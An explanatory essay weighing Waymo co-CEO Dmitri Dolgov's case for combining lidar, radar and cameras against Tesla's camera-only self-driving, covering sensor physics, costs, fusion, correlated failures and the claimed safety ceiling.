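# Dmitri Dolgov's case for lidar, radar and cameras against camera-only self-driving

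## The two sensor strategies and what Dolgov has said about them

Waymo and Tesla use different sensors to detect what surrounds their self-driving cars. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, uses cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that maps the surroundings in three dimensions with laser pulses. Tesla, Elon Musk's electric-car company, uses only cameras. It argues that people drive with two eyes and a brain, so a car with good enough cameras and AI should be able to drive too.

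Dmitri Dolgov argues for using lidar and radar as well as cameras. *Building the World's Most Trusted Driver* (George and Dolgov, 2024) describes how he came to the field through a 2007 contest for driverless cars that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held in a mock city. In 2009 he and about a dozen others started Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo in 2016, and he is now its co-chief executive. He accepts that cameras alone can bring a car to roughly human performance, but he argues that a car with nobody at the wheel also needs lidar and radar if it is to be much safer than a human driver.

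### What each sensor measures

A camera passively records the light that reaches it. It captures color at high resolution, so it can tell a red light from a green one. But a flat image contains no distances, so software has to infer them, for instance from how an object's size and position change between frames. In *Seeing Like a Sedan*, Miller describes the trouble this gave the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns, whose camera-guided Mercedes sedans drove on European highways in the mid-1990s. When another car cut in suddenly, the system needed several frames to locate it, which is a long time at autobahn speed. Neural networks now estimate depth far better than Dickmanns's software could, but the results are still estimates. Cameras also get too little light in darkness, and a low sun or oncoming headlights can blind them.

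Lidar fires millions of laser pulses a second and times each echo. Light travels about 30 centimeters in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after one microsecond has hit something 150 meters away. Together the echoes form a "point cloud", a detailed 3D picture of the surroundings. Because lidar supplies its own light, the picture is as good at night as during the day, but particles in the air degrade it by scattering the laser light.

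Radar does the same with radio waves, which are around 4,000 times longer than lidar's, according to Inverse's 2019 interview *Waymo CTO Dmitri Dolgov on Dust Storms, Lidar, Tesla, and Expansion*. Waves of that length pass through fog, snow and heavy rain with little loss, but they give a much coarser picture. Radar also measures speed directly, using the Doppler effect. An approaching object raises the frequency of the echo by twice the closing speed divided by the wavelength. With a wave of 4 millimeters and a closing speed of 20 meters per second, the shift is 10,000 cycles per second, which the radar can measure without waiting for a second reading of the object's position.

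Dust is harder to generalize about. Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short*, a report on a 2026 talk by Dolgov, describes a clip from a Phoenix dust storm in which the camera shows almost nothing while the lidar detects a pedestrian at the roadside. But in Miller's account of Stanley, the Stanford car that won DARPA's 2005 desert race, dust obscures both camera and lidar, and only the radar still registers metal obstacles. Dolgov said on Cheeky Pint, the podcast of Stripe co-founder John Collison, that lidar can perform better or worse than a camera in fog, depending on the size of the particles. If dust behaves similarly, that would partly reconcile the two accounts, and the Phoenix clip would show that lidar can detect what a camera misses, but not how often it does.

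### Driver assistance and driverless operation

How much a blinded camera matters depends on whether a human is supervising the car. A driver-assistance system steers and brakes, but a human must watch the road and take over when needed. In driverless operation, which Waymo calls "rider-only", no human in the car is responsible for driving. The car industry uses a finer scale, on which Waymo's service counts as Level 4 (no human intervention, within set limits of place and conditions) and a car that could drive anywhere a human could would be Level 5. In *Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov discusses “prescience and patience”*, a June 2025 interview in The Michigan Engineer, Dolgov reduced the scale to one distinction: "either you need a human driver behind the wheel, or you don't."

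Tesla sells driver assistance and also operates camera-only driverless cars on a small scale. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which it sells to car owners, is driver assistance despite its name. Tesla also opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with a safety monitor in the passenger seat. Electrek reported that by August 2026 the company had confirmed 380,000 miles with no human supervising.

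The company's plan has been to get from driver assistance to driverless cars by improving the software. Dolgov told Collison that he sees them as "fundamentally two different problems", and that it is deceptive to place them on a single scale of difficulty. He did not call the jump impossible, but he said it is a jump in kind, and that the hardest parts of building a driverless system are very different from the work of building driver assistance. Sensor failure is one example of the difference. If a camera fails, a driver-assistance system can hand control to a person, but a driverless car has to manage with what it can still sense, at least well enough to stop safely.

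### How the two companies chose their hardware

Waymo's approach is the older one. Carnegie Mellon's Boss, which won the 2007 DARPA contest, carried eleven lidars and four radars as well as cameras, and the companies that followed largely assumed that a driverless car would combine all three. Waymo has kept all three types through every redesign but has changed the number of sensors considerably. Inverse listed the sensors on the 2019 cars. 9to5Google gives the counts for the fifth generation, which uses Jaguar I-Pace cars, and Waymo (2024) gives those for the sixth.

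| Waymo hardware | Cameras | Lidars | Radars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars of 2019 | 8 (primary) | 6 | 6 |
| Fifth generation, unveiled by March 2020 | 29 | 5 | 6 |
| Sixth generation, presented in August 2024 | 13 | 4 | 6 |

Waymo's sixth-generation system has 23 sensors, down from 40 in the fifth, and 16 of the 17 sensors removed were cameras. Waymo (2026) attributes this to a new 17-megapixel camera chip, which covers the same view with fewer cameras than 5- or 8-megapixel chips would need. Because a robotaxi has no driver to wipe a lens, Waymo also builds in equipment to clean the sensors. The fifth generation has wipers and nozzles (Waymo, 2020), and the sixth has cleaning equipment that Waymo can adapt to colder climates. In February 2026, Waymo announced that the sixth generation would begin driving without a human, on a purpose-built passenger vehicle called the Ojai.

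In 2016, Tesla began equipping all its cars with cameras and computers meant for eventual self-driving. It publicly broke with the rest of the field at an investor event on April 22, 2019, where Musk said that "lidar is a fool's errand and anyone relying on lidar is doomed." Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's senior director of AI, argued that people had driven to the event using their eyes and their own neural networks ("You were not shooting lasers out of your eyes"). He added that signs, lights and lane markings are all made for human vision, so the information is visual. He considered lidar a shortcut that gives "a false sense of progress".

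Tesla's cars still had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which measure short distances with sound, on the day of that speech. Electrek reports that Tesla removed the radar in 2021 and the ultrasonic sensors in 2022. So Musk's famous remark was an attack on lidar, not on active sensors in general, and the camera-only policy came later. Miller connects that policy to Musk's general taste for deleting components ("the best part is no part"). Musk has since also argued that when sensors disagree, it is unclear which one the car should rely on, a problem he calls sensor contention.

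### Dolgov's statements from 2019 to 2026

In 2019, when Dolgov was Waymo's chief technology officer, Inverse asked him about Musk's remark. He said that all the sensors would play a key role and that "it's not about one versus the other", because they complement each other and together make the safest driver Waymo can build. He cited the Phoenix dust storms as a condition that affects each sensor differently. He did not predict in that interview how far a car without lidar could get.

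By October 2021 he was co-chief executive, and in Scale AI's *Data-Driven AI for Autonomous Vehicles With Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo* (2021) he described the same design of cameras, lidars and radars, each with long range and a full view around the car. In the 2024 conversation with David George, a venture investor, he distinguished driver assistance from full autonomy more firmly, though he was discussing AI models rather than sensors. He said that a large AI model trained as a whole, from sensor data to the planned path, could produce a great demonstration or a driver-assistance system almost at once but would still fall short of full autonomy.

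In March 2026 Collison asked Dolgov on Cheeky Pint whether the online arguments over cameras and lidar interest an expert. Dolgov replied that the usual debate is "losing a lot of the nuance". He explained that one system in Waymo's car takes in data from all the sensors and forms a joint estimate, rather than switching from camera to radar in fog or comparing three separate pictures. He said a model that takes in only camera images and outputs a path drives well in ordinary conditions and might be enough for a driver-assistance product, but it cannot handle enough of the rare cases to reach the level of safety Waymo wants.

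He put this most sharply in a talk at Startup School, an event run by the start-up investor Y Combinator, which the press reported in August 2026. CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* prints the central passage. Dolgov first conceded that humans drive with just their eyes, and that cameras are "a very reasonable way to go" for matching them or for building an assistance product. He also granted that more sensors bring "higher complexity" as well as higher performance. But for a driverless car meant to be far safer than a person, he said, "weak sensing just leads to a safety curve that flattens out way too early."

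Dolgov never mentioned Tesla in the talk. Electrek, which is often critical of the company, called the talk "a direct shot at it". That is Electrek's interpretation, though a natural one, since Tesla is the best-known user of cameras alone. "Weak sensing" is a looser term than "camera-only" and could also describe a car with a poor lidar.

The physics in these statements hardly changes in seven years, and dust storms come up again, but Dolgov now draws a stronger conclusion from it. In 2019 he said that several kinds of sensor make a better driver than fewer, which could be true even if a camera-only car became very safe. In 2026 he said that weak sensing falls short of the safety a driverless car should have. A camera-only fleet with a long driverless record as good as Waymo's would refute that claim. His wording has also moved away from his company's. Waymo wrote in 2024 that redundancy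 provides "safe backup functions", while Dolgov told the Startup School audience that the sensor types are "not backups to each other".

### What the sensors cost, and what a large fleet is worth

Both sides agree that cameras are cheaper than lidar. Boss's sensors cost more than $250,000 in 2007, not counting the computers. Miller estimates that in 2019 a Waymo car may have carried over $100,000 worth of sensors and computing equipment, while Tesla's approach added perhaps $2,000 to the price of building a car. The 2019 figures are rough because the companies keep the real ones secret, but they differ by a factor of about fifty, so Tesla's approach would still be cheaper even if either figure were far off.

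Dolgov replies that the cost gap is closing. He said at Startup School that each generation of Waymo's hardware has cost drastically less than the one before, so anyone who bets against lidar because of today's price is betting on "a number that has a fairly short shelf life". He compares lidar to radar, which was once bulky, expensive aircraft equipment. Carmakers can now buy a decent automotive radar for tens of dollars. Waymo uses imaging radar, a richer type whose price has also dropped a long way but, by Dolgov's account, not as far as that of ordinary radar. He told Collison that the sixth-generation hardware as a whole costs a fraction of the fifth, and about as much as "a fancy ADAS system", a high-end driver-assistance package. In its February 2026 announcement, Waymo also said that lidar had become cheaper because of its spread into consumer cars, but gave no price.

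The direction of these claims is plausible, because lidar is appearing in ordinary cars, but outsiders can't check the size of the claims. The price of a complete vehicle also includes the car itself, and The Robot Report noted in its coverage of the sixth generation that Waymo had not disclosed what its vehicles cost to make. Electrek repeated hearsay that the car, sensors and computers together were approaching $60,000, and supposed that Tesla might keep an advantage of about $20,000 per car. It did not give a source for the first figure or explain how it reached the second.

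If the $20,000 figure is right, how much it matters depends on how far the car drives. Dolgov said in March 2026 that about 3,000 Waymo cars were covering over 4 million miles a week, or roughly 69,000 miles per car per year. Over an assumed working life of four years, $20,000 adds about 7 cents to the cost of each mile, before repairs and cleaning. The 2019 figure of $100,000 would have added 36 cents. A private owner who drives 12,000 miles a year would pay about 42 cents a mile for the $20,000 over four years, and would pay it up front. Cost was therefore a serious objection to lidar in 2019, and it still is for cars sold to the public, which are most of Tesla's business. The objection is now much weaker for robotaxis, though leaving a sensor out still saves money.

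Tesla also planned to use its cheap hardware to collect data, since every car sold with cameras could record the road. Karpathy described a loop in which Tesla looks for situations its software handles badly, finds similar ones in recordings from customers' cars, trains a better network on them and sends it to the fleet. Miller writes that as of 2019, Teslas had driven over a billion miles with the Autopilot assistance system, compared with about 10 million miles for Waymo. The fleet has since grown into the millions; a federal investigation opened in October 2024 covered some 2.4 million Teslas.

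Dolgov agrees that data matters but disputes how to count it. He told George that "it's not just counting the miles or hours" and that a model needs data that teaches it the rare cases. By then Waymo had driven more than 15 million miles without a human driver and tens of billions in simulation, where engineers can turn one odd event into thousands of variations. This is a fair answer to anyone who compares only total miles, but a weaker one to Karpathy, whose loop is designed to find rare cases. A fleet of millions will come across more of them than a fleet of 3,000. Waymo can use simulation to multiply the events it knows about and to invent others, but its engineers then have to judge how realistic the invented events are.

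The fleet's sensors limit its advantage. Tesla's customers can supply a huge number of examples of strange behavior on the road, which a network needs to predict what a cyclist or a truck will do next. They supply much less data about pedestrians hidden from the camera by glare or dust, because the recordings don't show them.

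## Whether several sensors make a car safer or only add conflict

Lidar and radar can supply measurements that camera recordings lack, but the car must combine them with the images, and sometimes they conflict. Dolgov argues that the combination is much better than any single sensor, while Musk argues that it is worse than cameras alone. Some of the confusion comes from the word "redundancy", which people in the field use to mean at least three different things.

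### Three meanings of redundancy

By "redundancy", an engineer may mean a spare part that does nothing until the main part fails. The word can also mean overlapping measurement, where different sensors measure the same scene all the time and the car uses all of them, or a damaged car's ability to reach a safe place. A car can have one of these without the others. If every camera had an identical spare beside it, the spare could take over when a lens cracked, but a dust storm would blind both cameras.

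Dolgov said that the sensor types are "not backups to each other", meaning that none of them is a spare. Electrek reports that he called the fused picture "vastly superior to what you get with any one sensor", which is a claim about overlapping measurement. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, is more willing to speak of redundancy. In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), he writes that the three sensor types give the car a "rich, redundant world view", and he lists their complementary strengths as a further benefit. A year earlier, he told a conference that lidar and radar provide "an additional safety net", according to *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025). He explained this as having adequate data "under all conditions", which again describes sensors that all work at once rather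 than spares.

The two men seem to agree about how the car works but differ over what to call it. "Not backups" is best read as "not merely backups", because Dolgov's own talk included a case where some sensors stood in for another. A Waymo car caught a tree branch that its wipers could not shake off, and it used its other sensors to drive back to the depot. Summify's *Waymo Co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov* also reports that he recommended fully redundant systems with several levels of fallback, but it is a machine-made summary of the talk and so only weak evidence.

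### How Waymo combines its sensors

A camera produces a grid of colored pixels, a lidar produces points in space, and a radar produces echoes with speeds attached. Software can't add these together directly. Dolgov told Cheeky Pint that each sensor type in Waymo's car has its own encoder, a neural network that converts raw data into lists of numbers that represent what is useful in it. The encoders' outputs go into the joint estimate, which a decoder uses to determine how to drive.

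Waymo trains this chain end to end, using the error in the final output to correct every layer, including the encoders. The encoders can then learn to keep the details that matter for driving. Dolgov contrasts this with forcing everything "through some narrow funnel" between the encoder and the decoder.

Combining sensor data before classifying objects matters most when the evidence is faint. Suppose separate camera and lidar programs each had to report either "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". A dim shape in the image and a few stray lidar points might each fall just short of the relevant program's threshold. Both programs would then report "no pedestrian", and no later step could recover the evidence. A system that receives both faint signals can combine them before deciding whether a pedestrian is there.

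For the same reason, the car doesn't need to switch sensors when conditions change. Dolgov said that a camera facing a low sun still gives "some noisy signal", which the system can keep using even though it adds little information. Thirumalai writes that Waymo treats its detailed maps as another such input, which helps when visibility is poor.

### Dolgov's examples from the road

Besides the Phoenix dust storm, Dolgov showed the Startup School audience clips of people climbing over a concrete barrier onto a road at night, and of children chasing dogs across a street with no headlights or streetlights on them. Electrek describes the camera image in each clip as nearly useless and the lidar image as clean. These are examples of overlapping measurement, as one would expect from the physics of the two sensors.

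Dolgov described a more surprising example to Cheeky Pint. A Waymo car in San Francisco was waiting at a red light when a bus crossed in front of it and stopped, partly blocking the lane. When the light turned green and the car began edging around the bus, its software marked a pedestrian on the far side. The car slowed and swung wider, and then a pedestrian walked out. Dolgov at first suspected noise or coincidence, because radar should not pass through a metal bus that size, and reflections and passengers blocked any view through the windows. But pulses from the lidars around the car's edges had bounced under the bus and returned a very noisy trace of the person's moving feet.

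Collison suggested that this was a perfect example of the value of fusion, but Dolgov credited intermediate representations, the explicit objects and roads that Waymo adds to its learned model. The story is weak evidence for fusion because a single sensor type supplied the decisive data. It is better evidence that good software can extract a lot from a faint lidar signal. A low-mounted camera might also have detected the feet under the bus in good light, though probably not at night.

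Waymo chose all of these clips. They prove that such events happen, but don't show how often lidar finds someone the cameras missed, how often the reverse happens, or how often lidar makes the car brake for nothing. The same is true of the videos Thirumalai showed in 2025. Mathews writes that in those videos, lidar picked up people about to enter the road when the cameras had not.

Tesla responds to concerns about darkness and glare by arguing that the camera chip records more than the picture on a screen shows. A chip that records 12 bits per pixel distinguishes 4,096 levels of brightness, while an ordinary 8-bit picture has 256. If the conversion merges every 16 levels into one, a pedestrian who is 5 levels brighter than the background can vanish from the picture but remain in the raw data. Tesla calls its use of such data "direct photon counting". In July 2025 it gave the National Highway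 Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, a presentation on the technique that included data from low-visibility situations. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked the agency to keep the marked material secret, arguing that publication would cause substantial competitive harm.

The principle is sound, and it weakens any argument based on how black the camera picture looks to an audience. How much it helps in practice is hard to judge while the data remain secret. Raw data can't restore light that dust scattered before it reached the lens, or detail in a pixel that the sun has saturated. They also can't show what a branch across the lens is blocking.

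### When sensors fail together

The statistical case for a second sensor depends on how often both sensors fail at the same time. In a hypothetical car, a camera and a lidar each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian one time in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). But if 10% of each sensor's misses come from a cause that defeats both, such as thick dust, that cause alone makes both sensors miss 1 pedestrian in 10,000. The pair then misses about a tenth as many pedestrians as one sensor would, but about a hundred times as many as it would if the misses were independent.

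Improving each sensor hardly helps at that point. If engineers halved the misses peculiar to each sensor, the combined miss rate would fall by less than 1%, because nearly all the remaining misses come from the shared cause. Adding a sensor that the dust does not affect would help more, and radar has that role in Waymo's design.

Causes other than weather can also make several sensors fail together. None of the three sensor types can detect a person entirely behind a concrete wall. Mud can cover several sensors that sit close together, and a power fault can shut them all down. The sensors also share the fusion software. All three types may register a person lying in the road, but if the one model that interprets their data has had no examples of such a case, it may discard the evidence. Joint processing gets more out of faint signals, as the funnel example showed, but it makes the sensors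 less independent than they would be with three separate detectors.

Waymo partly answers this in an August 2026 post, which describes a separate onboard system that checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic law. This system can catch a bad plan, but whether it can catch a missed pedestrian depends on whether it has its own access to the sensor data, which Thirumalai does not specify. He also gives no figure for how often the sensors fail together, which is the number an outsider would most need to estimate how safe the redundancy makes the car.

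### Musk's question: "which one wins?"

In an August 2025 post reprinted in Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla’s self-driving* (2025), Musk said that lidar and radar make a car less safe, and asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He said that this ambiguity increases risk and that Tesla had turned off its radars to increase safety. He also blamed sensor contention for keeping Waymo's cars off highways, though Waymo was already testing them there.

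The question has real force if the car follows a fixed rule. Keep the two sensors that each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and suppose that each also reports a pedestrian who isn't there in 1 of every 10,000 views of an empty road. If the errors are independent, the two obvious rules give these results:

| Rule | Pedestrians missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
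| Brake if either sensor reports a pedestrian | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 5,000 |
| Brake only if both do | about 1 in 500 | 1 in 100,000,000 |

A car that brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle has twice as many false alarms, and braking hard for nothing on a fast road may get it hit from behind. Requiring both sensors to agree doubles the number of obstacles it misses. If the camera always overrides the lidar, the lidar adds nothing. And if the second sensor is much worse than the first, its false alarms can outweigh its benefits. Ordinary car radar in 2021 had this weakness because it measured height poorly and could confuse a bridge over the road with a stopped vehicle on it.

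Tesla had direct experience of that problem. Musk told Electrek's editor in a private message in May 2021 that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduces signal/noise", but he conceded in the same exchange that high-resolution radar combined with vision would be better than vision alone. He objected that "such a radar does not exist", as Landymore quotes him in *Leaked DMs Show Elon Musk Blatantly Lying About Self-Driving Safety*. Electrek and Landymore both treat this as proof that he was lying in 2025. The exchange shows at least that in 2021 he was objecting to a poor sensor and did not think disagreement between sensors made every combination worse. Waymo's imaging radars come much closer to the high-resolution radar he said did not exist.

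Tesla's engineers may have had their own doubts about relying on cameras alone. According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news item relaying an Electrek story, NHTSA has demanded all material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The agency reportedly thinks the document may show what Tesla knew about the weaknesses of a camera-only system. The title suggests support for radar, but without the contents, outsiders can't tell whether the document reports test results or is one team's plea to keep its hardware.

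### Weighing evidence instead of picking a winner

The standard alternative to a fixed rule for handling disagreement between sensors is to treat each sensor's output as evidence and weigh it by how reliable that sensor is in the current conditions. Using Bayes' rule, the car's software starts with the odds that a pedestrian is there and multiplies them by a factor for each piece of evidence. The factor is the probability of that evidence if a pedestrian is present, divided by its probability if nobody is.

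Suppose the odds that a pedestrian is at some spot are 1:100 before any sensor readings. The lidar then registers a return that is 1,000 times more likely if a pedestrian is there than if not, which raises the odds to 10:1, but the camera detects nothing. At night, when the camera might miss half of all pedestrians, the lack of a detection multiplies the odds by about 1/2, which leaves them at 5:1 in favor of a pedestrian. In daylight, when the camera might miss only 1 in 100, it multiplies them by about 1/100, and they fall to 1:10.

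The sensors disagree in the same way both times, but the conclusions differ, and neither sensor always overrides the other. The car also doesn't need to be certain before it acts. Odds of 1:10 are a 9% chance that someone is in the road, which is enough reason to slow down, though not necessarily to brake hard. The bus example works the same way. A faint reflection that multiplies the odds by only 20 would leave them at 1:5 on an empty stretch of road. Beside a stopped bus, where the odds might start at 1:10, it would raise them to 2:1.

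Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur whom Electrek quotes against Musk, makes the same point about measurements such as distance. "Every channel has noise," he wrote, "but redundancy reduces uncertainty." For example, a camera might measure the distance to a car as 40 meters with a typical error of 3 meters, while a radar measures it as 44 meters with a typical error of 1 meter. The best combination weights each reading by one over its squared error, so the radar counts nine times as much. The result is 43.6 meters with a typical error of about 0.95 meters, slightly better than the radar alone. If the weights are correct and the errors are independent, adding even a poor sensor can't make the estimate worse.

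Musk's worry still applies when either of those two conditions fails. Multiplying the factors assumes that, given whether a pedestrian is there, an error in one sensor doesn't make an error in the other more likely. A mannequin at the roadside breaks this assumption because it looks like a person to the camera and has the shape of a person to the lidar. The two reports are then closer to one piece of evidence than two, and a system that multiplies them in full will be far too confident. The weights can also be wrong. If heavy spray produces so many false returns that the lidar's factor drops from 1,000 to 10, the correct odds of a pedestrian at night are 1:20. A system still using the old factor would put them at 5:1 and brake for the spray.

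Timing adds another source of error. A car moving at 20 meters per second travels a meter in 50 milliseconds, so if two sensors' clocks are that far apart, the software may attach a lidar return to the wrong part of the image. Training can also cause errors. Waymo's network learns its weights from data, so if lidar nearly always suffices in training, the network may come to make little use of the camera and then do poorly when the lidar fails. Engineers can counter this by blanking out a sensor at random during training.

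A camera-only car also has to choose between false alarms and misses when an image is unclear, and its overlapping cameras can disagree. Contention between sensors is thus a reason to do fusion well, and possibly to leave out a sensor that is bad enough. It fails as a general argument against lidar unless the errors lidar introduces in practice exceed those it prevents, which only measurement can settle.

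### Tests with and without a sensor

The cleanest way to test an extra sensor would be to train the same model with and without it and compare the results on the same roads. *WZPlanner* (2026), a study of path planning in work zones, did this with a model called BF++. It fine-tuned a camera version and a camera-plus-lidar version on three real-world scenarios and tested both on a fourth. It scored them by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses things or reports things that aren't there.

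| F1 score of BF++ | Camera | Camera and lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.840 | 0.844 |
| Work zones | 0.509 | 0.549 |
| Lanes | 0.895 | 0.882 |
| Trajectories | 0.990 | 0.990 |

Lidar helped most with work zones, the hardest category, where it raised the score by about 8%. It slightly lowered the score for lanes, a small instance of the problem Musk describes with added sensors. Lane markings are flat paint, so a sensor that measures shape adds little there. The planned paths scored 0.990 with and without lidar, which left almost no room for a difference to appear. The differences are modest and come from very few scenarios, and average scores are weak evidence about the rare, dark or dusty moments on which Dolgov rests his case. *WZPlanner* also found that lidar helped more on real data than in simulation, so simulated comparisons may understate its value.

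Public evidence on radar is at an earlier stage. *SpaRC-AD* (2025) added radar to a camera-based model that handles perception, prediction and planning together, and its developers presented it as the first such system on the main benchmarks. They tested it on recorded drives and in simulation, where, unlike in a recording, the model's choices affect what happens next. They argue that radar should help the model estimate depth, forecast motion and keep its planned path stable. Earlier work had already shown that radar improves object detection, but better detection doesn't necessarily lead to better driving.

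People also cite other studies in support of cameras alone, but these compare different systems. *PRIX* (2025) presents a camera-only driving model that rivals the best multi-sensor ones. This shows that a good design can make up for a missing sensor on a benchmark, but not how much the same design would improve with that sensor. *Camera-Only Bird's Eye View Perception* (2025) reports 92.1% of the detection performance of lidar-based systems, with the remaining gap mainly in depth, at long distances and in bad conditions. It gives the camera system's range as 50 to 60 meters, compared with 100 or more with lidar. A car at a freeway speed of 30 meters per second covers 60 meters in two seconds.

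Waymo is better placed than any of these researchers to run the test, and it says it has. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* reports that in training its models, the company found visibility far better with all three sensor types than with one or more removed. "If you just can't see it, the AI can't do much," Thirumalai said. Axios gives no figures and doesn't describe the test. In a post the same week, Thirumalai writes that "the data is clear" on the need for several sensor types, but he presents none of it with that claim.

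The missing details matter because a model built around lidar will do worse without it. A fair comparison would use a camera-only model that Waymo had retrained from scratch and tuned just as hard, with the money saved on lidar and radar spent on better cameras.

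## Whether camera-only driving reaches a safety ceiling

A missing sensor matters most if it limits the car in a way that no later software can repair. Dolgov thinks it does. His flattening curve describes a safety ceiling, a level at which a system's safety stops improving despite further work. His argument rests on four premises:

1. A driverless car should be "strongly superhuman", meaning much safer than a human driver.
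2. Each further nine of reliability costs about ten times as much effort as the one before.
3. With "weak sensing", safety stops improving before it reaches that level.
4. Better AI can't recover what the sensors never registered.

The wording of the last one is closer to Thirumalai's, who told Axios that "the AI can only make sense of what it sees".

### What a nine is worth

Engineers count reliability in nines, where 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three, so each added nine cuts failures by a factor of ten. A car that made a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles might seem excellent to its owner, who could drive for most of a year without seeing one. Waymo's fleet was driving 4 million miles a week in March 2026. At that mileage, the same error rate would produce 400 dangerous mistakes a week, and a rate of one per million miles would still produce four.

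Dolgov said on the Cheeky Pint podcast that each extra nine of reliability takes ten times as much work as the one before, which he called a "standard engineering rule of thumb". Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that "every single nine is the same amount of work". Over six nines, the last one takes 90% of the total work by Dolgov's rule and about 17% by Karpathy's.

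Neither man offered measurements, but the two rules may describe different things. Engineers learn from failures, and each nine makes failures ten times rarer, so collecting the same number takes ten times as many miles. If the fleet and the simulator also grow tenfold, collecting them takes no longer than before. Waymo's history fits this better than a tenfold rise in calendar time with each nine. According to Summify's account of the Startup School talk, the team met its first demonstration goals in about a year and a half and needed some 15 years to reach a product at scale. If each nine had taken ten times as long as the last, those 15 years would have added only one more nine.

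Neither rule implies a ceiling. If each additional nine of reliability takes ten times the effort, progress is slow but has no limit, and this applies to Waymo as much as to Tesla.

### The shape of the curve

Camera-only driving has a safety ceiling only if it causes some failures that better software can't remove. Suppose two cars have equally good software, which at first causes 1,000 failures per million miles in each, and every tenfold increase in effort removes nine-tenths of the software failures that remain. The camera-only car also has 10 failures per million miles that better software can't remove, because its sensors never registered the hazard. The car with several sensor types has 0.1 of these per million miles.

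| Effort spent on software | Failures per million miles, camera-only | Failures per million miles, several sensor types |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,010 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 110 | 100 |
| 100 | 20 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 10.1 | 0.2 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why early progress can mislead. The two cars have similar results in the first two rows, and the camera-only car may even be ahead if it is cheaper to develop. Electrek reports that Dolgov warned about developers who pick the technology with the fastest early gains, assume progress will continue at the same rate, and then hit a plateau "way before the performance that is required by your product."

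It is unclear whether Dolgov has measured such a plateau. He said "you find that" weak sensing flattens the curve, which sounds like experience, and Waymo has compared models with and without some of their sensors. But neither Electrek nor CleanTechnica, which printed the passage at length, reports any data behind the curve, so it is best treated as a sketch. The flattening follows from assuming that cameras miss some hazards entirely, and the real dispute is over how many they miss. If the camera-only car's 10 were really 0.1, the ceiling would be too high to matter.

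Tesla's results so far can't establish that camera-only driving has a safety ceiling, though Electrek argues that they "line up with the exact ceiling Dolgov described". A car with immature software would also have a poor record. Evidence of a ceiling would be a failure rate that stayed the same through several rounds of real improvement to the software.

### Whether the cameras have enough information

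Taken strictly, Thirumalai's point is a theorem that processing sensor data cannot add information about the scene. Software can still fill gaps using general knowledge about roads.

Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI, doesn't dispute this, but he denies that the data fall short. "The self-driving problem is not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem," he said at a conference on January 29, 2026. *Waymo Says Bar Higher Than Human Driving For Autonomy* (Jain, 2026) also quotes his reason: "The cameras have enough information already." He spoke months before Dolgov's Startup School talk, so he wasn't replying to the ceiling argument, but his claim contradicts the premise that argument most depends on.

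Elluswamy's best examples involve hazards in plain view. In one recording, a car ahead of a Tesla loses control, hits a barrier and bounces back into the Tesla's lane. The Tesla starts braking, at roughly 4 meters per second squared, before the other car reaches the barrier. The cameras had captured everything relevant, and the hard part was predicting what would happen next.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives a similar example, a burning vehicle with clear lanes around it. A sensor that measures shape would find room to pass. Waymo relies on a vision-language model, an AI model that handles both images and text, to interpret the camera data, and it can prompt the car to turn around. So a good part of what remains is an AI problem for both companies, though not all of it. A pedestrian hidden from the camera by dust is a different kind of case. Elluswamy has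 also shown a Tesla driving through dense fog, but neither that one successful drive nor Waymo's chosen clips of blinded cameras show how often cameras fail in such conditions.

One reply to Dolgov, which neither side makes much of, is that a car that can't see far can slow down. If a car reacts in half a second and then brakes at 6 meters per second squared, it can stop in time from 54 miles per hour when it can see 60 meters ahead, from 36 miles per hour at 30 meters, and from 24 miles per hour at 15 meters. Poor sight may therefore limit how fast and how often a camera-only car can drive, rather than how safely.

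Slowing down helps only if the car can tell that its view is poor. Fog is obvious, but headlight glare may hide a pedestrian without any sign that something is missing. A car that drives very slowly on a freeway is also a hazard.

### Human eyesight and human error

Dolgov calls human drivers a "proof of existence" for driving by sight, but he grants only that cameras can roughly match them. That may understate how safe camera-only driving can be, because people also crash for reasons other than failing to see.

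*Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026) presents attentiveness as the easy part of the problem, because a computer is never distracted and "doesn't argue with its spouse". Distraction, drinking and speeding aren't failures of eyesight, so a camera system free of these faults could be safer than people without seeing any better than they do.

How much safer a camera-only car could be than human drivers depends on the share of crashes that an attentive, sober and law-abiding driver would still have had. If that share is half, a car that sees as well as a person and behaves perfectly could be twice as safe as people are now, and if it is a tenth, the car could be ten times as safe. Any mistakes that machines make and people don't, such as braking for a shadow, reduce the gain. Crashes caused by bad behavior also overlap with those caused by limited sight, since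 a driver who speeds at night is going too fast for what the headlights show.

The safety ceiling for camera-only driving could therefore be well above the level of the average driver. But the argument from human error gives no reason to expect a camera-only car to be as safe as one with lidar, which has better sensors and never gets distracted either.

Elluswamy says people using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) are "2x safer" than those driving Teslas manually, over 10 billion miles. A human was watching the road during those miles, so the figure measures the combined safety of the person and the software.

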